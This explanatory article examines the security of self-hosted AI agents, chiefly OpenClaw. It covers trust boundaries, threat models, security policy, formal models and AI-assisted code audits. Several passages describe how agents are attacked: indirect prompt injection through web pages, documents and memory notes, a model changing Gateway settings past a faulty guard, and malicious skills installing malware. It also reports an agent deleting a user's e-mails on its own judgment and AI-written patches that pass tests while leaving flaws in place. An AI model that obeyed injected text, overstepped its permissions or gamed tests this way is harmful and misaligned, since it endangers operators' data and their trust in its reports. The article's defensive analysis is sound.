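# Security risks of self-hosted open-source AI agent software and how they are assessed

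## What self-hosted agents are and how they can fail

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that people install on a machine they control to let a large language model read messages, open files, use stored credentials and run commands there. The model itself usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the program reaches it over the internet. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, defines an autonomous agent as one that keeps its state between conversations, plans in several steps, calls outside tools, and can act without a person approving each step. A chatbot has no tools, so its mistakes have no effect outside the conversation until someone acts on them, but an agent may run a mistaken command before anyone has reviewed it.

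The best-known program of this type is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users talk to through ordinary messaging apps. A typical job is to watch a mailbox for security notices and send a Telegram message when one names a product the user runs (Help Net Security, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 2026). Other programs of this type include Hermes Agent, the coding agent OpenHands, and workflow builders such as Langflow and n8n, in which people link models to other services by drawing a diagram.

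### Who patches, configures and watches

The company that provides a hosted assistant runs the software on its own servers, so a fix reaches every customer at once. It also chooses the settings, and its staff can watch the traffic for signs of an attack. With a self-hosted agent, these tasks fall to the operator, the person or organisation that installs the program.

The difference is clearest in patching. OpenClaw's maintainers can release a fix, but it protects only the operators who install it. In February 2026 they added an automatic updater but left it off by default, according to changelogs-info's *openclaw 2026.2.22* (2026), a copy of the project's changelog. Updating by hand is tedious because releases are frequent. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 in the 230 days before the long pause that led to version 2.0, or about one every two days. Someone who updated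 monthly during that period would have skipped about a dozen versions each time.

The OpenClaw project regards its default settings as conservative. According to its *Security* page, a regular installation listens only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. Most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, and the agent works only in group chats that the operator has listed. However, the project's container images listen on an exposed address, and the operator has to add authentication. The maintainers locked down direct messages by default only in January 2026, according to the release notes *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.1.8*, so an old installation may behave quite differently from a new one.

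OpenClaw's maintainers do not see what an ordinary installation is doing. They receive even anonymous usage statistics only from operators who opt in, according to the notes for version 2.0 (*v2026.8.1*). The documentation offers an audit command, hardening guides and a page on what to do after a suspected break-in, but operators have to run the audit, follow the guides and notice the break-in themselves.

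Most users probably cannot do this work. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), credited the project with trying to keep users alert but thought most would not fully understand the problems. He saw a tension that patching does not remove, because an agent's access makes it both interesting and dangerous.

Self-hosting alone does not keep conversations private. Help Net Security points out that the model provider still receives every message, even in OpenClaw's incognito mode. Operators can avoid this by running a model on their own hardware, which OpenClaw supports.

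### OpenClaw and its parts

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, released the program on 24 November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project that let him instruct his Mac over WhatsApp. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), Steinberger says he built it in a matter of weeks by letting AI write the code, with little testing and little thought for security. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to that of its model Claude, and the project was renamed twice. Li and colleagues date the change to Moltbot to 27 January 2026 and the change to OpenClaw to 29 January. The project became famous within days, and by 3 March it had more stars on the code-hosting site GitHub than any other software project. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and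 stay open source. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with work from 933 contributors and, by Rudolph's estimate, about half of all the code changes the project had ever merged. It added an option to isolate sessions in separate containers on remote worker machines, but according to the release notes, "Direct execution remains the default", so an operator who wants the isolation has to turn it on.

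*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides OpenClaw into seven parts. The channels are adapters for Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and a dozen other messaging services. They pass incoming messages to the Gateway, an always-running process that connects the other parts, keeps the message queue and holds requests for approval. The agent runtime assembles the text for the model and sends it to the model provider, an outside service that returns the model's reply. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file, the runtime turns it into an action. Local execution is a privileged process on the user's machine that runs the commands.

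The last two components are skills and memory, which matter for security because they add text to the model's input. A skill is a third-party add-on, usually from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers in a skill: metadata that tell the agent when the skill applies, instructions in plain language, and resources such as scripts and templates. Memory consists of earlier conversations and notes that the agent keeps for later use. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* describes an agent that stores its configuration, long-term memory and skills in plain text files on the local disk, which the agent can rewrite. Version 2.0 moved conversation records into a database, but text the agent reads in one session can still affect what it does in later ones.

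### From a message to a command

When the owner of a home server asks her agent on Telegram how much disk space is left, even this harmless request crosses several trust boundaries before it becomes a command. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where the software should check them.

1. Telegram delivers the message to the channel adapter, which looks the sender up in a list of permitted people. Here the request passes from a public network into the installation. Each adapter performs this check in its own code, so there are about fifteen versions of it to get right.

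2. The adapter works out which conversation the message belongs to and places it in the Gateway's queue. Other programs can connect to the Gateway too, and this boundary separates whatever can reach its network port from control of the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, connecting programs normally need a token, a password or another proof of identity, and new devices need approval, although the Gateway can approve direct connections from the same machine automatically.

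3. The runtime assembles the text for the model from standing instructions, loaded skills, the earlier conversation and the new question. Passages by different authors, who deserve different degrees of trust, now sit side by side in one context.

4. The runtime sends that text to the model provider, and private data leave the owner's machine. The model replies with a tool call for a command that reports free disk space.

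5. The runtime forwards the tool call through the Gateway to local execution. At this point the output of a model turns into an action, and the maintainers do not regard the model as trustworthy: an advisory about agents changing the Gateway's settings, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, states that it is "not a trusted principal". Local execution can compare the command with a list of permitted ones and look for a person's approval. In the default set-up for a single trusted operator, however, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* has commands on the host run without an approval prompt.

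6. The command runs, either inside a Docker container, which walls it off from the rest of the machine, or directly on the host with all of the user's files in reach. Direct execution is again the default.

The command's output then goes back into the model's context, the model words an answer, and the adapter posts it on Telegram.

A default installation does little to limit the model's access to the host. Most of the protection comes from the first two steps, which determine who may talk to the agent. This matches the project's stated priorities, which put identity first, then the scope of what the agent may do, and the model last because the project assumes somebody will manage to manipulate it. OpenClaw describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

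The disk-space question involved no outside material. If the owner had asked for a summary of a web page, the model would have received text at step three from someone who had not passed the sender check at step one.

### Four kinds of failure

An attacker can make a self-hosted agent behave harmfully through a flaw in its code, an unsafe installation, hostile text that steers the model, or a harmful skill. These routes differ in who is at fault and what would fix the problem.

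A flaw in the code is a mistake by the people who wrote the program, and every installation of the affected version has it. In NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, for example, a user with permission to write messages but not to approve commands could approve them anyway, because a chat command took an internal route that skipped the permission check. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.2.2. Many flaws are similar, with a check present on one path and missing on another. GitLab briefly describes one that let people whom the operator had approved for private iMessage conversations also pass the check for group chats. A patch fixes a flaw in the code only if operators install it.

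Correct code can still be open to anyone if it is installed unsafely. Soon after OpenClaw became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln checked several dozen installations by hand and found eight completely unprotected. According to Xakep, the program trusted connections from the same machine, so when operators misconfigured a reverse proxy (a server that receives outside traffic and passes it on), it treated all internet traffic as local. Installation errors and design flaws are hard to separate here, because the operators made the error but the maintainers had chosen a design in which it removed all protection. Maintainers can make such errors less likely. In version 2.0, the guided setup stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication.

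The model can also fail when the code and settings are as intended. In prompt injection, the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attacker may send this text to the agent directly as a message. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an e-mail or the output of a tool. In the standard example, given by Wang and colleagues, an agent summarising a web page encounters hidden text telling it to disclose what is in its context.

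Conventional programs can keep commands and data apart, but a language model reads its owner's request and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text, and how it responds to each depends on learned behaviour. When the model returns a tool call, the software cannot tell whether the owner or the web page prompted it. The consequences depend on what else the agent can do. Li and colleagues use a common phrase, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An injected instruction can make such an agent send the data out. A personal assistant that answers e-mail has all three capabilities in normal use.

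Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, stress that this attack needs no vulnerability in the framework. They also write that experiments found OpenClaw highly likely to obey injected commands, but the study they cite for the attack dates from 2023, before OpenClaw existed. It shows that the attack works on language models, but not how often it works on OpenClaw. OpenClaw has had a partial defence since February 2026, when it began wrapping web content in a marking that identifies it as untrusted, according to the release notes *github openclaw/openclaw v2026.2.12*. The marking makes a model less likely to obey the content but cannot prevent it from doing so, which is why the maintainers advise operators to limit what a manipulated agent could do.

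A harmful skill reaches the agent because the operator installs it. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one whose instructions led the agent to install malware in two stages without triggering the checks on commands. This resembles prompt injection, since a skill's instructions are text that steers the model, but OpenClaw gives a skill the same standing as the operator's own instructions, while it treats a web page as outside content. A skill can also carry scripts, so it can do damage in the same way as ordinary malware. Operators can remove a harmful skill, but it is better to vet skills before anyone installs them. An early audit by the company Koi Security, which Li and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub.

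Real attacks often combine these kinds of failure. Hostile text may cause the model to issue a tool call, and a flaw in the code may then let that call do more than the operator's settings allow. Suwansathit and colleagues describe an attack that starts from a single tool call and combines three flaws, none of them rated critical, to gain full control of the host. Assessing such flaws one at a time will tend to underrate them.

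An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to organise old e-mails and lost many of them because the agent classified them as expired and deleted them. This is a reliability error rather than an attack, but it involves the same permissions, and a limit that contains a hijacked agent will usually also contain one that makes a mistake.

### The vocabulary of vulnerabilities

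When maintainers confirm a vulnerability, they usually publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. A CVE number identifies the vulnerability across databases. A CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. A CWE number identifies the type of weakness, such as a missing permission check.

In OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.28, a settings file in the agent's working folder could override the credentials that the program uses for its model provider. Someone with access only to that folder could use this flaw to expose secrets that should have been out of reach. The GitHub advisory and the CVE record have different identifiers, and OSV's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, links the two. The fixed version is numbered for May, but the CVE record appeared on 8 July 2026, so anyone who relied only on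 CVE records would have learned of the flaw late.

That entry gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.4, which counts as high. The score is based on a set of standard questions about the flaw. In this case, the attacker needs local access but no special privileges, a user has to take some ordinary action, and an attack can compromise the secrecy and integrity of data but leaves the program available. *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, shows that the same flaw scores 7.1 under the older version 3 of CVSS. A CVSS base score describes the flaw in general and cannot reflect whether a given operator's machine is exposed to it.

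The weakness type is also open to judgement. NVD's *CVE-2026-59261* (2026), an entry in the American national vulnerability database, lists two. Government analysts chose "insufficiently protected credentials", and the security company VulnCheck chose "incomplete list of disallowed inputs". Both are defensible, since the first describes what was affected and the second describes the programming mistake. A count of OpenClaw's weaknesses by type therefore depends on whose labels the counter uses. Totals similarly depend on which records are counted. Suwansathit and colleagues use 470 advisories filed by mid-April 2026, when only a fraction of that number had CVE records.

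Not every report leads to an advisory. A false positive is a reported finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability. Two measures describe how well a method of assessment separates real flaws from false ones:

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are real: real findings divided by all findings reported.
- Recall is the share of real flaws that the method reports: real findings divided by all real flaws present.

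Suppose a program contains 40 real flaws and a scanner reports 50 findings, of which 10 are real. Its precision is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, and its recall is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The maintainers have to read through 40 false alarms, and 30 flaws remain unreported. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, since a scanner that reports anything slightly suspicious will miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

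Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check each finding. Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws exist, including undiscovered ones, and nobody knows that for a real program. Researchers therefore test a method on code or skills whose flaws they already know, but the results hold only to the extent that the test set resembles real code or skills.

Zheng and colleagues studied 67,453 skill submissions to ClawHub that three scanners had checked for harmful skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, over 80 per cent were flagged by only one, and 0.69 per cent were flagged by all three. Each flag from a single scanner is either a false positive or a miss by the other two, and the counts alone don't show which. Zheng and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things, one for known malware in the files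 and another for dangerous meaning in the instructions. If so, combining their flags would raise recall but somewhat reduce precision.

A scanner's precision depends on what people have decided the software should prevent. A scanner that flags OpenClaw for running commands on the host without asking is correct about what the program does. But the maintainers would close the report, because they intend that behaviour for a single trusted operator, and the finding would count as a false positive. The same finding would be a serious warning for a company that let several departments share one Gateway.

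## Threat models and the question of what counts as a vulnerability

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, from whom, and on what assumptions. Security engineers use one to decide where to look for flaws and whether a finding matters. Both outside analysts and the OpenClaw project have written threat models of OpenClaw. The project also has a security policy that defines which reports its maintainers will accept as vulnerabilities. The project can rate a danger as critical in its threat model and still exclude it under the policy, which explains part of the public argument about how secure OpenClaw is.

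### How analysts build a threat model

An analyst usually starts with four lists. For the home server whose owner asks about disk space over Telegram, they might look like this:

- Assets: her files, her conversations, the stored credentials for her mailbox and model provider, and control of the machine.
- Actors: the owner, the people she has approved, strangers on Telegram, the authors of web pages and skills, and the model itself.
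- Entry points: the messaging channels, the Gateway's network port, the pages and files that the agent reads, and the installation of skills.
- Assumptions: for example, that any program connecting to the Gateway from her own machine acts for her.

The analyst then asks how each assumption could fail. The assumption about local connections failed in early 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* reports. Oasis Security pointed out that a browser is also a local program and a web page can make it connect to the Gateway. OpenClaw did not limit password guesses from local connections and approved new local devices without asking, so a malicious page could take over a visitor's agent. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.2.25.

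Finally, the analyst rates each failure by likelihood and impact and looks for a control that would prevent or limit it. The method misses any threat that nobody thinks of. Frameworks reduce this problem by giving analysts a fixed set of places to look.

### The MAESTRO analysis

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, applies MAESTRO, a framework for agent systems, to OpenClaw's source code. MAESTRO has seven layers: the language model, data, the agent framework, deployment, monitoring and evaluation, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of add-ons. The analysis lists 34 threats in the first six layers alone, most of them with a severity, the relevant source files and a mitigation.

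An exposed Gateway is one of the threats in the deployment layer. The asset is control of the agent, the entry point is the network port, and the assumption is that only the operator's own machine can reach that port. If the operator makes the Gateway listen on another network address without authentication, the assumption fails and anyone who can reach the machine can give the agent commands. Huang rates this threat as critical. The mitigations he names are the default loopback address, required authentication on any other address, and the audit command, which reports unsafe settings. Operators can check all three, and should, because the project's container images do not use the loopback default.

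Another critical threat, in the agent framework layer, is tool misuse through prompt injection, in which a hostile message leads the model to call the shell or the browser. The mitigations for this threat are weaker. Huang names logging every tool call, monitoring for unusual patterns, listing permitted and forbidden tools, and requiring approval for privileged commands. Logs help only after the damage is done, while the lists and approvals depend on the operator's configuration, and a default installation does not require approval.

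The monitoring may not exist. Huang lists the lack of anomaly detection as a gap in the monitoring and evaluation layer and writes that the system relies entirely on prevention. He also describes isolated sessions as the default, but according to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, all direct messages share one session by default. Some of his other mitigations, such as signatures for skills, are recommendations. His mitigations are therefore best treated as claims to check against the code.

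The analysis is more useful for its breadth than for its count of threats. It includes problems that a search for programming errors would not find, such as logs that an intruder could alter and the absence of regular red-teaming. But a single attack can appear in several layers. Hostile text is listed as a message to the model, as an uploaded file, and as misuse of tools, so the number of threats does not measure how insecure the program is.

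OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Because the list covers agents in general, analysts can use it to check a single product's threat model for omissions. Zheng and colleagues, citing OWASP, report that newly deployed agents often have exposed management ports and processes with elevated privileges. The exposed ports are a more general form of Huang's Gateway threat. The elevated privileges increase the damage from almost any other failure, which is easy to overlook in a list that treats each threat separately.

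Threats can be organised in other ways. Wang and colleagues use three layers, covering attacks on the agent's reasoning, its execution of actions and its communication with others. Suwansathit and colleagues derive ten attack surfaces from published advisories. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, started from incidents that security researchers had reported and matched them to techniques and mitigations. Threats found this way are less speculative, but the method misses any that nobody has reported yet.

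### The project's own threat model

OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* also uses MITRE's catalogue and has five trust boundaries: channel access, session isolation, tool execution, external content, and the supply of skills. Anyone can propose a new threat. According to the project's contributor guide, the maintainers look at a proposal within 48 hours, and they check that the attack is feasible and confirm its risk rating before adding it.

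The ratings include these:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | High | Critical | Critical |
| Malicious skill | High | Critical | Critical |
| Theft of credentials through a skill | Medium | Critical | Critical |
| Unauthorised commands | Medium | Critical | High |
| Indirect prompt injection | High | High | High |
| Exhaustion of resources | High | Medium | High |
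| Evasion of ClawHub's moderation | High | Medium | Medium |

The risk levels in the table do not follow from likelihood and impact. Credential theft and unauthorised commands have the same likelihood and impact but different risk levels, as do the last two threats. Either the project also weighs something else, or its reviewers rated the threats inconsistently.

The project also combines threats into chains. In one, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past ClawHub's moderation and uses it to collect credentials. The project acknowledges that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges, so moderation is the main obstacle in this chain. The project's two most urgent recommendations are to sandbox skills and to validate the model's output before sensitive actions.

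According to OpenClaw's *Security Policy* and the release notes for version 2.0, the Docker sandbox for running tools is off by default and commands run on the host. The threat model lists the sandbox as the default, so an operator who relied on the threat model alone would think the installation was better protected than it is.

### What the security policy excludes

The security policy, rather than the threat model, defines which reports count. To get a quick decision, a researcher has to identify the exact location in the code, demonstrate the problem on a current version, show that its effect crosses a documented trust boundary, and explain why no exclusion applies. The maintainers justify these requirements by the volume of AI-generated scanner findings they receive. They have no budget to pay researchers, and weak reports take time away from valid ones.

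The best-known exclusion concerns prompt injection. In February 2026, the policy in OpenClaw version 2026.2.19 excluded "prompt injection attacks" without qualification. The later wording excludes them only if they do not also bypass a control such as authentication, the tool policy or the sandbox. Researchers can therefore report hostile text that gets a command past the list of permitted commands, but the maintainers will close a report showing only that hostile text made the model run a command it was already allowed to run. The maintainers place their security boundaries outside the model, so they learn nothing new from a successful manipulation alone.

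The policy also excludes attacks between people who share a Gateway but do not trust each other. In OpenClaw's trust model, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read the transcripts of every other agent's sessions on the same Gateway. If two departments of a company shared a Gateway and an employee in sales got the agent to reveal a conversation from human resources, the company would call this a data breach, but the maintainers would regard it as expected behaviour in an unsupported set-up. They advise a separate Gateway for each group, preferably with its own operating-system account or machine.

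Earlier OpenClaw documentation described one trusted operator for each Gateway, while the current version also supports a team whose members trust each other. Named roles limit what each team member's connection can do, but the project describes them as guardrails for collaboration and does not offer them as isolation between hostile users.

The maintainers also exclude harm from plugins that the operator chose to install. Plugins run inside the Gateway's own process and have the same privileges, so if a trusted operator installs a malicious plugin and it steals files, the maintainers do not count this as a vulnerability in OpenClaw. They would count a flaw that let someone load a plugin without authentication. The rule does not mention skills, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since the operator chooses those too. This is compatible with the threat model's critical rating for malicious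 skills, because the danger is real but a patch for the Gateway would not remove it. Reducing it depends mostly on ClawHub's moderation and the operator's choice of skills.

These exclusions follow from treating OpenClaw as a personal assistant with its owner's powers. A user's ability to delete files from a command line is not normally considered a vulnerability in the command line. If the maintainers accepted every report that an authorised user had done something powerful, they would have to remove the functions people install the program for.

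### The same change as a vulnerability and as expected operation

Under these rules, the same action can lead to opposite verdicts. An operator who changes the Gateway's settings, for example to loosen restrictions on running commands, is doing something ordinary. The project treats anyone who can edit the configuration file as a trusted operator, so it does not count that person's ability to weaken the program's security as a vulnerability.

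The model could make the same change through a tool for managing the Gateway, and there the maintainers rated it as a high-severity vulnerability. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the tool was supposed to block changes to sensitive settings using a list of forbidden ones. The maintainers updated this list by hand, and it fell behind as they added settings to the program. A manipulated model with access to the tool could therefore change settings for command execution, network behaviour or credential handling, and the changes could survive a restart. In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, so the tool now blocks changes to any setting they have not explicitly allowed.

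The maintainers accepted the report because the check was an explicit boundary between the model and the operator, and the model had crossed it. They might otherwise have closed the report because the tool is available only to the owner.

The distinction is harder to defend in a default installation, where the model can also run commands on the host without approval. A manipulated model could presumably use such a command to edit the configuration file, with much the same result for the owner as if it had used the faulty tool. Under the policy, this would still be prompt injection without a boundary bypass, because there was no applicable check to fail.

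### The critics' reply

Critics of the project mostly accept its description of how OpenClaw works but object to treating that design as a given. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* describes work by the security company Zenity Labs, whose researchers argue that the central problem is architectural, because OpenClaw relies mainly on the language model's own safeguards to tell the user's instructions from other text. In their demonstration, a manipulated document gave an attacker a lasting channel to the agent, with no further action by the user. Zheng and colleagues similarly write that OpenClaw grants high privileges without matching protection.

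The maintainers can argue that no one knows how to make a language model reliably resist hostile text, and that closing a report does not mean denying the risk. They openly describe the danger in their documentation. Jamieson O'Reilly, the project's security adviser, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business. He called OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment".

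The critics have a stronger case about the default settings. The maintainers say they aim to limit what a manipulated model can do, but the sandbox and approval prompts that would do this are off in the standard set-up for one operator. Advisories cover flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, but not the practice of leaving it off. Turning on a protection therefore exposes an installation to more recognised vulnerabilities, even though it makes the installation safer.

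The OpenClaw policy's treatment of the agent's memory is also open to question. It treats memory files as trusted and considers anyone who can edit them to have already crossed the operator boundary. But the agent can write to its own workspace, and the policy treats the model as untrusted. If hostile text causes the agent to save a false note, that note could influence later sessions from a place the project trusts. The policy seems to be written for an intruder who edits the files directly, and it fits this indirect route poorly.

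The scope rules still help a small group of maintainers decide which reports need a patch. They are a poor guide for operators deciding whether to connect an agent to a company mailbox, because they exclude risks that the project itself rates among the highest. Operators need a separate threat model that covers their own installation, including who can message the agent and which accounts it can access.

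Zheng and colleagues report that joint guidance issued in 2026 by Australia's cyber security centre and agencies of other countries classifies autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors. This implies that operators should plan for the agent as a possible way into the network. For that planning, it matters little whether the attacker gets in through a flaw with a CVE number or through a document that the agent was supposed to read.

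### Machine-checked models

The project has a written threat model, and for some of its boundaries it has also checked the intended rules by computer. It modeled these rules in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A model checker called TLC begins at the starting state, follows every permitted step, and tests whether a chosen property holds in each state it reaches. If the property fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure. Otherwise, the property holds throughout the finite set of states that TLC explored.

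One of the models concerns pairing requests from unknown senders. OpenClaw limits the number of pending requests for each channel, to three according to Huang. Suppose two are pending and two more strangers write at the same moment. If the program counts the pending requests in one step and stores the new one in another, it may count two for both strangers before storing either request. It then accepts both, leaving four pending. An ordinary test would produce this order of events only by luck, but TLC finds it because it tries every order. If the program locks the list while it counts and stores, the second request has to wait and is then refused.

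The project keeps both versions of this model. The one with the lock should pass and the one without it should fail. The faulty version is there to show that the check can detect the error, since a badly written property might pass whatever the program did. Other models, many of them with a similar faulty twin, cover these properties:

- A password or token keeps unauthenticated attackers out of a Gateway that listens beyond the local machine.
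- A command runs on a paired device only if the operator's list permits it and, where the settings require approval, someone has approved it. Nobody can reuse an old approval.
- In a group where the agent responds only when someone mentions it, an unauthorised member cannot get round this with a control command.
- Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions if the operator has chosen a setting that isolates them.

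The results apply to the models, which OpenClaw warns can diverge from the program. The models do not run automatically when someone changes the main code. Their README, *clawdbot formal models*, describes an automatic comparison with the program for the names and groupings of tools, but this would not detect a difference in logic. A model can also omit an important detail. A model built on the assumption that a password stops strangers will pass even when the real Gateway allows unlimited guesses, as it did for local connections before version 2026.2.25.

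Outsiders also cannot easily check the project's claim that the models pass. An earlier version of the OpenClaw documentation described the repository of models as maintained, but the current version describes it as no longer publicly reachable.

Even a correct proof would depend on the configuration. The property about separate sessions holds only if the operator chooses an isolating setting, and the default is a single shared session. An operator who lets several people use the agent without changing the default gets no benefit from the proof.

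The proofs do not cover the language model. TLC needs an explicit description of every step a system can take, and nobody can write one for a language model's response to an e-mail. Engineers can at most treat the model as a component that could make any request, and then check what the surrounding software permits. Every property listed above would still hold if a hostile e-mail caused the model to send a private file through a channel it is allowed to use.

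## Code audits by security engineers and AI systems

OpenClaw's machine-checked models describe how its permission checks should work. In a code audit, reviewers look for places where the program works differently from those models. They examine one specific version of the source code, confirm each suspected flaw and rate its severity.

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI's models help search open-source projects for flaws and security engineers check the results. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities across 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical.

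### From scoping to publication

Reviewers and maintainers agree on a scope before an audit begins. In the procedure described in OpenAI's programme announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask maintainers what the project needs and where extra work would help most. One maintainer, in a comment on Trail of Bits' page for the programme, valued the chance to point out code that had received little attention. The scope also limits what an audit can find, since engineers who spend all their time on the Gateway are unlikely to notice a flaw in the WhatsApp adapter.

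The reviewers then pick one version to audit, normally a single commit, which is a saved state of the code. Developers keep changing the program during the audit, so without a fixed version, a flaw could move or disappear before an engineer finishes describing it.

Engineers traditionally search by reading the code and following a request from the point where it enters to the point where it takes effect. AI models now do much of the searching in Patch the Planet, often with one of these techniques:

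- Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and records what breaks. In Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, the company estimates that OpenAI's model GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing set-up in under a day that would have taken a specialist two to three weeks.
- Variant analysis starts from old vulnerabilities. For each one, the system works out the underlying mistake, looks for the same mistake elsewhere, filters out likely false positives and duplicates, and passes the rest to an engineer.
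- Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike. If their answers differ, at least one of them may have a bug.

Variant analysis probably suits OpenClaw best. OpenClaw's typical flaw is a missing permission check, which fuzzing tends to miss because it doesn't cause a crash, and the project's hundreds of past advisories give auditors many known mistakes to look for again.

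At this stage the reviewers have only candidates. Anthropic (2026), which runs a similar programme called Project Glasswing, uses that word for every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has sorted them. An engineer has to reproduce each one by making the flaw occur in a running copy of the program. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model had produced 23,019 candidates by May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91 per cent. The reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the rest could be much lower.

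Maintainers can also disagree with the reviewers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Glasswing. He had analysed 34 by early November, and 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). One reason for such disagreements is that a real bug may not break any promise the project makes about security. A maintainer who took part in Patch the Planet said other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but "almost always wrong about the security model". Trail of Bits found that good project documentation helped a lot. A Python cryptography library's security documentation, for example, sharply reduced false positives among the models' candidates. OpenClaw's security policy can serve the same purpose.

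Severity ratings need a separate check because, as Trail of Bits observed, models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. Help Net Security compared the model's ratings with later ones for 27 flaws from Anthropic's programme that had CVE numbers. The ratings differed in 14 cases, and the model's was too high in 13 of them. The model rated one flaw in the workflow program Temporal as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The source code alone does not show how hard such a credential is to get. People who report flaws in OpenClaw also overrate them. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that, by the end of April, the maintainers had closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical because they were invalid.

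Fixing flaws often takes longer than finding them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 217 of the 5,276 flaws that Anthropic's programme had validated and listed publicly, or about 4 per cent, according to an analysis described in Infosecurity Magazine. Engineers in Patch the Planet write patches as well as reports, and Trail of Bits counts 472 accepted patches for 2,055 reported issues, or 23 per cent. The two programmes count different things, so the gap is only weak evidence of which works better, but it fits many maintainers' complaint that they need time for repairs more than they need reports.

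After a fix, someone should repeat the original demonstration on the patched program and look for other routes to the same result. This retest matters more when an AI model wrote the patch. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password had two leading models patch six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. A patch passed only if it closed every known route and did not wrongly change how the program behaved, and few did. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. Trail of Bits, citing data from its own consulting work and Patch the Planet, objects that the benchmark misrepresents AI patching, though it also released tools for testing and reviewing security fixes. ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw has repaired all "actionable" issues from the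 audit but mentions no retest.

Reviewers report flaws privately and publish them last, so that maintainers can release a fix before attackers learn of them. The risk of waiting is that someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of October 2026 describes critical flaws in the programming language PHP that the security company Wiz discovered independently of the programme. OpenClaw's fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release, so operators can tell from the version number whether they have the fixes without knowing about the individual flaws.

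### The recurring causes in OpenClaw

According to ClawBeat, the audit repeatedly found the same few mistakes. In each, a permission check exists but covers only part of what it should protect.

Some permission limits were lost when a request had several steps. Suppose a colleague with limited rights asks the agent for a report, and the agent starts a second session to collect the figures. If the second session does not inherit the colleague's limits, it may read files the colleague could not open directly, even though the program checked the original request correctly. Agents are especially prone to this mistake because they routinely divide a job among sessions, tools and scheduled tasks, and developers have to pass the permissions along at every transfer.

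Other flaws arose because the program had several internal names for the same thing. A person might appear as a phone number in one part and as an account identifier in another. If the operator blocks one name but part of the program checks the other, the block has no effect. The usual fix is to convert every name to a single identifier before checking anything.

In a third group of flaws, the program checked one thing and then acted on another. For example, an owner might approve a command that runs a script, and the script might change before the command runs, so the program would run content the owner hadn't approved. The catalogue of weakness types lists the timing-dependent version of this mistake as "time-of-check time-of-use", and a record in the GCVE vulnerability database gives an earlier OpenClaw flaw that label.

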